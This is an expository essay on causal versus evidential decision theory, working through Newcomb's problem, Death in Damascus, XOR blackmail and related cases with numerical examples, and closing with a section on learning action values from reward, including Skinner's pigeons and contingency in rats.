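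Sjölander shows how this works using structural equations, which calculate each variable from its direct causes and an error term that covers everything the graph leaves out. A complete set of error terms represents one person. To intervene on smoking, we replace its equation with a fixed value and recalculate everything downstream. The result is what would happen to that person, and averaging over the population gives the interventional probability. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities, which connects this version to Joyce's.

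An action can have a real effect on an outcome and also be associated with it through a common cause. The following example has both. It adapts a case from the philosopher Huw Price that *Egan and Agents* discusses, in which an early stage of migraine makes people eat chocolate. In Price's story chocolate itself is harmless, but suppose that it slightly raises the risk. Coco knows these figures but can't tell whether the early stage has begun:

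| Early stage | Share of days | How often she eats chocolate | Migraine risk with chocolate | Migraine risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 25% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Absent | 75% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Chocolate is worth +3 to Coco and a migraine −20. Out of 100 days, she eats chocolate on 30, and the early stage of a migraine is present on 15 of those, compared with only 10 of the 70 days without chocolate. So P(migraine | eat) = 0.55 and P(migraine | abstain) = 0.20. On a direct application of evidential decision theory (EDT), eating is worth 3 − 0.55 × 20 = −8 and abstaining is worth −0.20 × 20 = −4, so she should abstain.

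For Lewis's formula, there is one dependency hypothesis for each row of the table. If the early stage is present, eating is worth 3 − 18 = −15 and abstaining −16. If it is absent, eating is worth −1 and abstaining −2. Weighting these by her credences in the two hypotheses gives:

- eating: 0.25 × (−15) + 0.75 × (−1) = −4.5
- abstaining: 0.25 × (−16) + 0.75 × (−2) = −5.5

For the do-formula, we first average the migraine risks, using the same weights:

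- P(migraine | do(eat)) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375
- P(migraine | do(abstain)) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275

Eating is then worth 3 − 0.375 × 20 = −4.5 and abstaining −0.275 × 20 = −5.5, exactly as before. The two methods agree because they contain the same sum. When the hypotheses cover all the common causes of the act and the outcome,

P(o | do(a)) = P(K₁) × P(o | a and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × P(o | a and Kₙ)

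The do-formula averages over the hypotheses before bringing in the utilities, and Lewis's formula brings them in first.

Both formulas count the harm that chocolate does, a 10-point increase in risk that amounts to a loss of 2 units for Coco, so she should eat chocolate only if she values it at more than 2. The direct application of EDT counts the whole 35-point gap, which sets the threshold at 7.

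#### When the agent is unsure of the causal facts

Coco knows the graph and its probabilities. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* shows how the formulas can give different values for an agent who doesn't know these. Suppose an agent is equally confident in two hypotheses. One says there is a 90% chance that she will intervene in favor of some act and a 90% chance of a good outcome, while the other puts both chances at 10%. Under each hypothesis, the intervention and the outcome are independent.

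Her credence in the good outcome starts at 0.5. If she learns that she has intervened, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her credence in the good outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she weights the outcome by this new credence, she values the intervention partly as good news, which CDT was meant to prevent.

To fix this, Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) combines the two approaches. The agent treats each candidate causal model as a dependency hypothesis, calculates the effect of the intervention within each model, and averages the results using credences that don't depend on the act. In this example, the weight on the good outcome then stays at 0.5. The essay argues that interventions are then unnecessary. If the hypotheses are detailed enough, ordinary conditional probabilities within each one are sufficient, as they were for Coco. It also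 notes that random electromagnetic fluctuations in someone's muscles could count as interventions in the technical sense, although nobody chooses them.

### What it means to raise a probability

The common summary of CDT, that it values an action for making good outcomes more probable, is misleading if "more probable" means only that the outcome occurs more often when the action is taken than when it isn't. Suppose Coco also has a pill and, as with the chocolate, takes it on 60% of early-stage days and 20% of other days. The pill lowers her risk of migraine from 80% to 70% on early-stage days and from 10% to 5% on other days. She will still have migraines on 37.5% of the days when she takes it and only 20% of the days when she doesn't. The pill looks harmful because she is more likely to take it on early-stage days, when migraines are more common.

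The comparison therefore has to hold the background causes fixed, but not the factors that the action influences. If chocolate causes migraines by changing something in Coco's blood, comparing only days with the same blood chemistry would hide the effect. We therefore need causal knowledge to choose which factors to hold fixed.

An action can affect an outcome along several paths. Eating chocolate might raise Coco's risk of migraine by 15 percentage points through one of the chocolate's ingredients and lower it by 5 points by relieving her hunger. Her decision should depend on the total effect, a 10-point increase.

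The paths can cancel out completely. In a case that Gallow takes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, you want a window broken and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whatever you do. CDT gives you no reason to throw, since throwing would take effort and gain you nothing.

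Hedden concludes that causal decision theory (CDT) should be called "counterfactual" instead of "causal". Gallow would keep the name because the theory concerns what an agent's choice influences, even though it doesn't count everything her act causes toward the act's value. On this account, the usual summary of CDT as choosing the act with the best effects is correct only when the act's effects depend on whether the agent performs it.

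### Where the causal beliefs come from

EDT can evaluate chocolate using only the figures 0.55 and 0.20, but CDT also requires a view about why they differ. The same two figures fit several causal stories:

| What explains the difference | P(migraine \| do(eat)) | P(migraine \| do(abstain)) |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate alone | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Chocolate and the early stage, as in Coco's case | 0.375 | 0.275 |
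| The early stage alone | 0.305 | 0.305 |

Coco can divide her credence among the stories without knowing which is true, and treat each as a set of dependency hypotheses. But she needs some credence about causes, which she can't get from the two original figures.

CDT is also less demanding because, as Joyce points out, it doesn't need agents to have credences about their own acts. Defining P(migraine | eat), by contrast, requires Coco to have a credence that she will eat the chocolate. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can't have such credences while deliberating, though Joyce thinks they can.

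An agent could get causal beliefs from experiments or from statistical methods for inferring causal graphs. Those methods rely on the causal Markov condition, which links graphs to probabilities. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only the variable's own effects can give us further information about it, so data can count against a graph. The philosopher Timothy Williamson describes a more everyday source, which is imagination trained by past experience. We learn what would happen if we did something by imagining doing it and seeing what reliably follows.

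Defenders of EDT may need causal beliefs too. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that sophisticated versions of the theory work because they in effect condition on whatever confounds the act and the outcome. The tickle defence conditions on a craving, and Jeffrey's ratifiability test conditions on the agent's own decision. Vassend adds that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the two theories no longer differ.

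Alternatively, causal beliefs may come from thinking about decisions. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) defines cause and effect using the basic concepts of decision theory. Under this definition, whether one thing causes another can depend on which decisions are available.

### Price's challenge

If causal beliefs come from the practice of deciding, they may not be an independent check on evidential reasoning. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011) develops this idea by comparing causation with chance. Lewis held that if you know a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally have a credence of 0.5 in heads. He thought guiding credence in this way was part of what made something a chance. He made an exception for people with direct evidence about the result, such as from a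 reliable crystal ball, who should follow that evidence instead.

Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's support for CDT. Imagine a gambler who is offered a bet that wins $3 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $2 if it lands tails. A seer who has never been wrong tells him that if he bets, the coin will land tails. His betting doesn't influence the coin. If he weights the results by their chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = $0.50, and he should take it. If he follows the seer's evidence, he expects to lose $2. Gallow proves that the main versions of CDT agree, but the proofs exclude evidence of this kind. Lewis called such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

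To resolve the conflict, Price adapts philosopher Ned Hall's proposal about chance. Hall would let every kind of evidence count, so a reliable crystal ball would show that the chances themselves are strange. Price proposes that if, in a suitably extreme case, a choice remains strong evidence for an outcome, this shows that causation is strange. He holds that causal beliefs, by their nature, determine the conditional credences a deliberating agent should use. EDT and CDT then become "the subjective and objective faces of the same practical coin".

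This doesn't commit Price to recommending that Susan abstain. He sides with causal theorists in realistic cases and with evidential theorists only in the most "supernatural" ones. In a 1986 paper, he made a point similar to Eells's. On that view, smoking would be no sign of the gene to someone deliberating, so evidential and causal reasoning would agree.

Price expects critics to call his proposal a verbal trick, because renaming a correlation can't make an irrational act rational. A causal theorist can support this objection with Gallow's account of influence. If a predictor filled a box yesterday, the contents would have been the same whatever the agent chose today, so she has no control over them. Price could answer that the theorist is assuming the agent's choice leaves the contents unchanged, which he disputes in the extreme cases.

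Causal theorists also deny that foreknowledge gives them reason to move towards Price's position. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that where cases involving foreknowledge are a problem for CDT, the problem is an old one in a new form. Adam Bales argues that CDT can handle these cases without adding anything from EDT.

CDT may even be able to incorporate Price's account of causal belief. Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce deliberately left room for disagreement about what causal influence is, so a causal theorist could keep Lewis's formula and use Price's account to determine which dependency hypotheses are possible. That theorist would still disagree with other causal theorists about extreme predictors, but not about Coco. On either view, Coco has to separate the 10 points of risk that chocolate adds from the 35 points that it indicates.

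## Arguments from cases where the two rules disagree

The predictor who fills a box in advance comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. The problem has since been the main test case in the dispute between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT).

An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and she knows that his forecasts are usually right.

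| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice she makes. EDT gives these values:

- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

With R = 0.9, they come to $900,000 and $101,000. One box comes out ahead whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so EDT needs a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss. CDT instead uses c, her credence that the million is already in the box, which is the same for both acts because neither act influences the contents:

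- one box: c × 1,000,000
- both boxes: c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The second box adds $1,000 at every value of c.

### Dominance and the wealth of one-boxers

The causal calculation is a dominance argument for taking both boxes, since doing so is better whether or not the million is there. Nozick imagined a friend standing behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that the agent takes both.

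Dominance reasoning misled the student who thought that studying was wasted effort. Causal theorists therefore allow it only over facts that the choice doesn't influence, which include the contents of the box. Evidential theorists reject it even there, because the choice is evidence about the contents.

One-boxers also ask why two-boxers end up so much poorer if two-boxing is rational, which philosophers call the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) considers a predictor who is right 99% of the time. On average, people who take one box leave with $990,000 and people who take both leave with $11,000.

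The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. He gives most one-boxers a full box and most two-boxers an empty one before they choose, so the two groups have different opportunities. Each two-boxer takes all the money available to her, while each one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that taking both boxes is rational and that most people who do so end up with $1,000.

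The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this sound less like an excuse for losing by separating the act from the preparation for it. Someone who expects to meet the predictor has a causal reason to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor may detect the disposition and fill the box. If she arrives unprepared, her failure to prepare may have been a mistake by CDT's standards, but CDT still recommends taking both boxes. On this view, though, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to choose irrationally, which opponents of CDT find hard to accept.

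### Predictors that could exist

Many philosophers have treated Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal thinks this is why the debate has lasted 57 years. In August 2026, he described predictors that someone with enough money and few scruples could build.

His predictor sorts people into categories and forecasts each person's choice from the choices that earlier people in the same category made. Suppose that 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% or so of the larger one. The predictor is then right for about 77% of the people who take one box and about 77% of those who take both. At that accuracy, EDT values taking one box at about $770,000 and taking both at about $231,000.

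The 77% figure is hard to apply to the person choosing. If she knows which group she belongs to and how the predictor treats it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and EDT also recommends taking both. Neal shows that the figure can still apply if she doesn't know her group or can't tell how its members tend to choose, though private knowledge about herself may shift it. In one set of his examples, with an overall accuracy of 70%, the figure for a particular participant ranges from about 56% to 74%, and the two theories still recommend different choices across that range.

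A little experimental evidence suggests that such forecasts are possible. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. The program didn't exist, but the researchers later found a simple rule, based on those earlier answers, that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. Since they chose the rule using the same 40 people, it would probably be less accurate for others.

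#### The case for taking both

Neal argues for two-boxing by moving in steps from Susan's cigarettes to Newcomb's problem. In his first step, everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion are more likely to follow a decision rule that recommends smoking. The lesion doesn't produce a craving, so Susan can't tell whether she has it by noticing one, and EDT appears to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke, for the same reason as before. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, since a real one would also have to promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation.

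The second step is an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, with the same forecast for everybody. The predictor fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves every box empty if most would take both. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who starts out undecided between these and regards herself as typical should treat her own choice as a sample of one:

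P(80% are one-boxers | I take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But within any population, everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The argument from wealth no longer seems to apply.

The one-boxers' advantage returns if we compare many populations. One-boxers are more common where the boxes are full, so they are richer on average. Neal considers a similar comparison between groups of embezzlers and answers that nobody controls which group she belongs to. But evidential theorists claim only that a person's choice is evidence about which group she is in.

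Neal says that in the standard problem, a person's choice and the forecast might be linked through her education, her genes or the books in the town library. If she knew exactly what the links were, taking both boxes would plainly be right. Since this holds for every possible set of links, he concludes that taking both boxes is also right when she doesn't know which set is real. He suspects that uncertainty about the links tempts people to reason as though their choice could affect what is in the box.

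#### When the prediction is a simulation

Forecasts based on the categories a person belongs to can't plausibly reach 99.99% accuracy. Neal thinks that level of accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. If so, the person choosing can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, which changes what CDT recommends.

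If she is real, taking only one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and wants the real participant to do well. The causal advantage of one box is then:

0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does. If the simulated chooser didn't care about the real one, or if simulations weren't conscious and she could be sure she was real, CDT would recommend taking both boxes again. Neal adds that a predictor could easily copy an AI program running on an ordinary digital computer and predict its choice perfectly, but leaves open whether the right choice is the same for a program as for a person.

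His argument undermines an intuition that supports EDT. People find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is nearly infallible, but if a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the agent, CDT may recommend one-boxing in that case too.

### Cases against causal decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about the forecast. Critics have looked for cases where it does, and where leaning towards an act changes the value CDT gives it. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* describes one with a million closed boxes. Alice can take $1,000 or pick one closed box, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box he expects her to pick. If she thinks the money is equally likely to be in any of them, CDT values each box at $1, so she takes the $1,000 and passes up an almost certain million.

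A causal theorist can reply that her credences needn't stay so evenly spread. If she notices herself leaning towards box 3679 and becomes more than 0.1% confident that the money is there, CDT will rank that box above the $1,000. But then whether she gets the million depends on whether she has a hunch, which is strange.

#### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper discussed the best-known unstable case in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already chosen a city using a very reliable forecast of where he will be. As soon as he decides on either city, he has strong evidence that Death is waiting there, so the other city looks safer.

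Suppose that survival is worth 1,000,000 to the man, the journey costs 1,000 and Death's forecasts are 99% accurate. If he is sure he will stay, staying is worth 10,000 under CDT and fleeing is worth 989,000. If he is sure he will flee, fleeing is worth 9,000 under CDT and staying is worth 990,000. Under EDT, each action is valued on the assumption that he takes it, so staying is worth 10,000 and fleeing is worth 9,000. EDT therefore recommends staying, which saves him the fare.

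Defenders of CDT such as Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce reply that he should keep deliberating until his beliefs stop changing. The two acts are worth the same to him when his credence that Death is in Damascus reaches 0.5005. He is then about equally likely to stay or go, and CDT permits either. The critic will answer that CDT shouldn't permit him to spend 1,000 on a journey that gives him no better chance of surviving. If he could choose the city by tossing a coin that Death can't forecast, he would have an even chance of survival. EDT would recommend tossing it, and CDT would permit it if his credence were 0.5005.

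#### The psychopath button

In a case that Andy Egan published in 2007, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, but he believes that almost nobody except a psychopath would press the button.

Egan's verdict doesn't depend on exact numbers, but some illustrative ones help. Let doing nothing be worth 0, killing the psychopaths and surviving +10, and dying −100. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is now 5%, but it would be 90% if he learned that he was going to press. Pressing then has these values:

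- under CDT: 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = +4.5
- under EDT: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

CDT tells him to press, and most people find this plainly wrong. Egan also accepted that EDT fails in cases like Susan's, so he thought both theories needed replacing.

The reply from deliberation works better here than in Damascus. As Paul leans towards pressing, he becomes more suspicious of himself. Once his credence that he is a psychopath reaches 1 in 11, pressing is worth no more than doing nothing, so CDT no longer recommends pressing. If learning that he would refrain would lower that credence to 1%, he reaches that point when he is only about 9% confident that he will press. But CDT still permits pressing at that point, and critics think it shouldn't. A ratifiability test doesn't help, because each act looks worse than the other once he has decided on it.

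#### Newcomb insurance

Causal theorists tell one-boxers that they could have done better. Ahmed designed the Newcomb insurance problem to show that followers of CDT are open to the same charge. The transparent box is now empty and the opaque one contains $100 or nothing. After choosing, but before seeing what she has won, the agent must bet on the forecast. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total depends on both choices:

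| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Take both, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take one, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. Once she has chosen her boxes, a bet that he was right is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and the opposite bet is worth −$5. EDT and CDT both therefore tell her to bet that he was right. But whatever he forecast, "take both, bet wrong" beats "take one, bet right" by $50, and "take one, bet wrong" beats "take both, bet right" by $50. A follower of CDT who makes the two choices in turn therefore takes both and bets right, a plan that CDT would have rejected at the start. Ahmed admits that EDT is exposed to the same complaint, but argues that causal theorists can't use it against one-boxers.

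Neal replies that no realistic predictor could set this problem. Suppose an agent uses CDT to choose a whole plan, and has a credence p that the predictor expected her to take one box. "Take both, bet wrong" is worth 200p − 25 to her, and "take one, bet wrong" is worth 75, so they tie when p is 0.5. Leaning towards either plan changes p and makes the other look better, so she goes back and forth, and her final choice is effectively random. If her choice is independent of the forecast, and the forecast is equally likely to be one box or two, the predictor will be right only half the time, however often she takes one box. But the problem requires an accuracy above 75%.

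That argument covers people who choose a plan as a whole. Someone who foresees that she will bet on the predictor being right, and chooses her boxes accordingly, doesn't go back and forth. She takes one box if p starts above 0.5 and both if it starts below, and leaning towards either choice strengthens her reason to make it. She still ends up with a plan that does worse whatever the forecast was. A causal theorist can say that she controls one choice at a time and made each correctly. Neal also considers a predictor who simulates her in detail. In that case CDT, after some further reasoning, agrees with EDT that she should take one box and bet that he was right, for a nearly certain $125.

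#### Selling boxes to causal reasoners

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which following CDT loses money on average in a single choice. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. The seller has predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. His predictions are right 75% of the time.

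The seller left at most one box empty, so at least one contains $3. The buyer's credences that the first and second boxes contain money must therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it. But only 25% of the boxes people buy contain money. Buyers therefore average 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the seller makes an average of 25 cents per sale. EDT uses the 25% figure and recommends buying nothing.

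Further deliberation doesn't help the buyer as it might help Paul. If she leans towards the first box, the second looks better, and if she leans towards refusing, both boxes look better than refusing. Refusing is never the best option under CDT, whatever her credences, because she is always sure that at least one box contains $3.

In a second version, she loses money for certain rather than on average. Suppose that on Monday she can pay 20 cents to avoid the offer on Tuesday. She foresees that on Tuesday she would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT she should pay. She is then 20 cents poorer, although she could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

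The causal theorist's best reply challenges the seller's accuracy. If the buyer can pick a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't forecast, the chosen box will contain money at least half the time, and she will make at least 50 cents on average. The case therefore has to rule out randomising. Neal suspects that a follower of CDT would in effect randomise anyway by going back and forth between the options, as in Newcomb insurance, but he leaves open whether his argument extends to this case. His argument is least convincing for a program whose deliberation the seller can run in advance.

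Others doubt how much losing money proves about a decision rule. Abram Demski, discussing a related argument that bookmakers can exploit CDT, asks how much special status such arguments deserve. He also notes that the loss is negligible when the exploited action is very improbable.

### Cases against evidential decision theory

The seller profits from agents who ignore what their choice indicates, whereas the blackmailer in XOR blackmail profits from agents who consider it. (XOR means "one or the other, but not both".) An agent thinks there is a 1% chance that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites, and can predict her behavior perfectly, sends her a letter demanding $1,000. In the letter, he truthfully explains that he sends it only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or the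 house has termites and she won't.

Once she has the letter, paying would show that the house has no termites, and refusing would show that it does. EDT therefore recommends paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a causal graph for a similar problem about a scandal, in which CDT treats the payment as an intervention.

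The argument from wealth can count against EDT here. Among 100 homeowners who would all pay, one has termites and receives no letter, and the other 99 receive letters and pay $1,000 each, so their total loss is $1,099,000. Among 100 who would all refuse, only the one with termites receives a letter, and their total loss is $1,000,000. The 99 payers without termites receive letters only because they would pay.

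An evidential theorist can answer that this comparison is wrong for someone who already has a letter, because among people who receive one, those who pay lose $1,000 each and those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. She can add that EDT would have recommended committing to refuse before any letter arrived. But then followers of EDT have a reason to bind themselves against what it later recommends, and one-boxers make the same complaint about CDT. Alternatively, she could adopt a ratifiability test. An agent who has decided to pay can infer that her house is sound and that she would do better to keep the $1,000, so paying fails the test and refusing passes.

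#### Paying to learn what won't change the choice

Another case concerns the value of information, and we can work it with Susan's figures. Suppose that she has no telltale craving, so that EDT tells her to abstain, at a value of about −7.6. She can also take a genetic test first, and EDT will then tell her to smoke whatever the result. The plan to take the test and then smoke is worth:

0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 5 = −4

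Under EDT, she should therefore pay up to about 3.6 for a test even though she will act the same way whatever the result. Under CDT, smoking without the test has a value of −4, so she should save the fee and smoke now. Neal makes this objection using his version of the case, in which the lesion affects people's decision rules, and calls paying "clearly irrational".

Ahmed replies to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information. Smoking would be a sign of the gene before the test but not after it. Anyone who insists that this difference can't matter unless her beliefs about causes change is assuming that EDT is false. The reply is consistent, but it means that Susan is paying to stop her smoking from being evidence that she has the gene.

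#### An unwelcome reason not to vote

Neal's voting case is closer to ordinary life. You are tolerant, which inclines people to support the liberal candidate in an election, and conscientious, which inclines them to support the conservative. Your tolerance outweighs your conscientiousness, so you support the liberal. You also think that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as you do. Your voting would therefore be evidence that conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the conservative. Under EDT, staying at home could be the better choice even if voting were no burden to you.

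The evidence in such a case may be very weak, however. In a similar calculation for the prisoner's dilemma, Neal shows that someone who has watched 100 comparable people divide evenly should let her own choice change her estimate of how others will choose by only about half a percentage point. A voter who knows past turnout figures would learn even less from her own choice. But if voting is free and one vote almost never decides the result, even a small amount of bad news could outweigh the expected benefit of voting.

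### What it means for a rule to do well

Both sides appeal to results, but they get different answers because they compare different people. Sjölander complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Scoring acts by their conditional values would favor EDT from the start, as scoring by causal values would favor CDT. In June 2026, he proposed a measure for the theories themselves. A policy-maker asks how well off people would be on average if everyone in a population were made to follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education. The score for a theory d is E(U(d)), the population average of U(d), where U(d) is the utility a person would have if someone set her decision theory to d.

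With Susan's figures, followers of EDT all abstain, because they rely on statistics from the existing population, while followers of CDT all smoke. Each group's average is then the causal value of the act it chooses, which is −14 for EDT and −4 for CDT.

Sjölander proposes a third rule, personal decision theory, under which each agent maximises her own expected utility given an intervention on her act. EDT and CDT, as he defines them, use averages over a population instead. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining, and that each person's better option is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Everyone smokes under CDT, for an average utility of 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory each person takes her better option and the average is 1.

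He proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other under two assumptions:

- Each theory's followers have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses.
- The theory a person follows affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose.

Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, because each theory selects one act for everyone, and CDT selects the act with the best average effect.

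The first assumption is far more demanding for personal decision theory than for its rivals. In Sjölander's model, an agent's full description determines everything that would happen to her under each act. To have correct beliefs about her own case, she would need to know exactly how each option would turn out, and she would then have little use for a decision theory. Many philosophers would also say that CDT already requires an agent to use everything she knows about herself, which makes the population version an unusual target.

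Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor can detect which theory people follow. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that he predicts two-boxing when the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. Imposing CDT gives each person $1,000 more from the transparent box and, on average, Δ × $1,000,000 less from the opaque one, so CDT scores higher only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies on age and education, which the imposed theory doesn't change, Δ is zero and CDT yields $1,000 more per person. If he can infer the theory from people's brains or behavior, EDT yields up to $999,000 more.

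An evidential theorist might object that this measure is causal, since it assesses theories by intervening on them. She would rather compare people who already follow each theory, as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument does. In a world with Neal's lesion, that comparison would make CDT look responsible for cancers that the lesion caused. A policy-maker deciding what to teach, or a developer deciding which rule to program, needs to know the effect of imposing the rule.

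Even so, neither rule wins everywhere. Applying Sjölander's measure to the cases above, and assuming that the blackmailer and the seller stay as accurate as before, gives these averages:

| Case | Everyone follows EDT | Everyone follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Susan's cigarettes | −14 | −4 |
| Newcomb, perfect forecasts that track the theory | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| XOR blackmail | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
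| The box seller | $0 | −$0.25 |

EDT does better against the predictor and the seller, whose forecasts depend on the rule people follow. The blackmailer's forecasts also depend on that rule, but he uses them to choose whom to threaten. If people follow EDT, he has 99 targets in every 100 houses instead of one.

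## Learning the value of actions from reward

Unlike the choosers in Newcomb's problem, who know how the boxes work and how often the predictor is right, most agents have to learn such things from experience. The philosopher John Pollock asked how an artificial agent could acquire its values in this way. In *Evaluative Cognition*, he points out that an agent can't store a value for every possible situation, since just 300 yes-or-no features combine into more situations than there are particles in the universe. It has to store values for individual features and add them up.

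Designers can't supply most of these values in advance, because an agent can't value something like democracy until it has learned what democracy is. Pollock's agent therefore starts with what he calls situation-liking, a general sense of how much it likes its current situation. In people, hunger and pain affect situation-liking directly. Conditioning then attaches value to other things that the agent learns to recognise. Pollock sees no alternative to conditioning, but he calls it "a rather crude mechanism".

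Learned likings can be wrong. Pollock describes a woman who sincerely says that she likes foreign travel, although she has never enjoyed a trip. He thinks a liking is open to rational criticism if its object doesn't causally contribute to the agent's liking her situation. His formula for the expected value of a state S is:

EV(S) = EXP(value-caused-by(S) / S occurs)

EXP is an average, and the slash means "given that". The value caused by S is the change in situation-liking that S brings about, added up over time. Smoking causes Susan 10 units of pleasure and no harm, so it scores 10 regardless of how many smokers get cancer.

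Pollock's formula averages over the cases in which S occurs, so its result can differ from CDT's when the effect of S varies. Suppose that chocolate harmed Coco only on days when a migraine had already begun its early stage. Those days are half of her chocolate days but only a quarter of all days. Read literally, Pollock's formula would then count twice as much harm as CDT does. Under either approach, the agent needs to know what S causes, and it may not be able to learn this just by noticing what tends to come before a reward.

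### Rewards that arrive anyway

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described feeding hungry pigeons at fixed intervals, regardless of what they were doing. A hopper gave each bird five seconds' access to food, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight pigeons developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

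Skinner argued that the habits arose by accident. A bird happens to be turning when food arrives, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives. The habits could last a long time. After Skinner stopped the food for one bird that had learned to hop from side to side, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit had almost disappeared. He wrote that the pigeon behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behavior and the food.

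If accidents produce the habits, different birds should pick up different ones. But Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) found that their pigeons all came to peck the wall around the hopper shortly before feeding. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) fed four pigeons every 15 seconds. None pecked the wall, but they still behaved almost identically, bobbing and stepping along the wall. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, pigeons circled as if foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers feeding behavior typical of the species. Skinner stood by his observation, and in a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page he says he has repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration.

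The pigeons are therefore weak evidence that animals credit whatever they were doing when a reward arrived. A better test varies what happens when the animal does nothing. The contingency between an action a and an outcome o is:

ΔP = P(o | a) − P(o | no a)

Suppose a reward arrives in 30% of seconds, whatever an agent does. Over 1,000 seconds, the agent presses a lever in 400 and rests in 600. It receives 120 rewards while pressing and 180 while resting, so the probability of reward is 0.3 either way and the contingency is zero. If the agent counted only the rewards that came with a press, it would credit pressing with all 120. Comparing the two rates shows that pressing doesn't increase reward, so if pressing takes any effort, the agent should rest.

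Rats are sensitive to this difference. In 1980, the psychologist Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water. The experiment set one probability of water for each second with a press and another for each second without one. The rats pressed often when water depended on pressing. They pressed much less when the two probabilities were equal, even though water followed a press as often as before.

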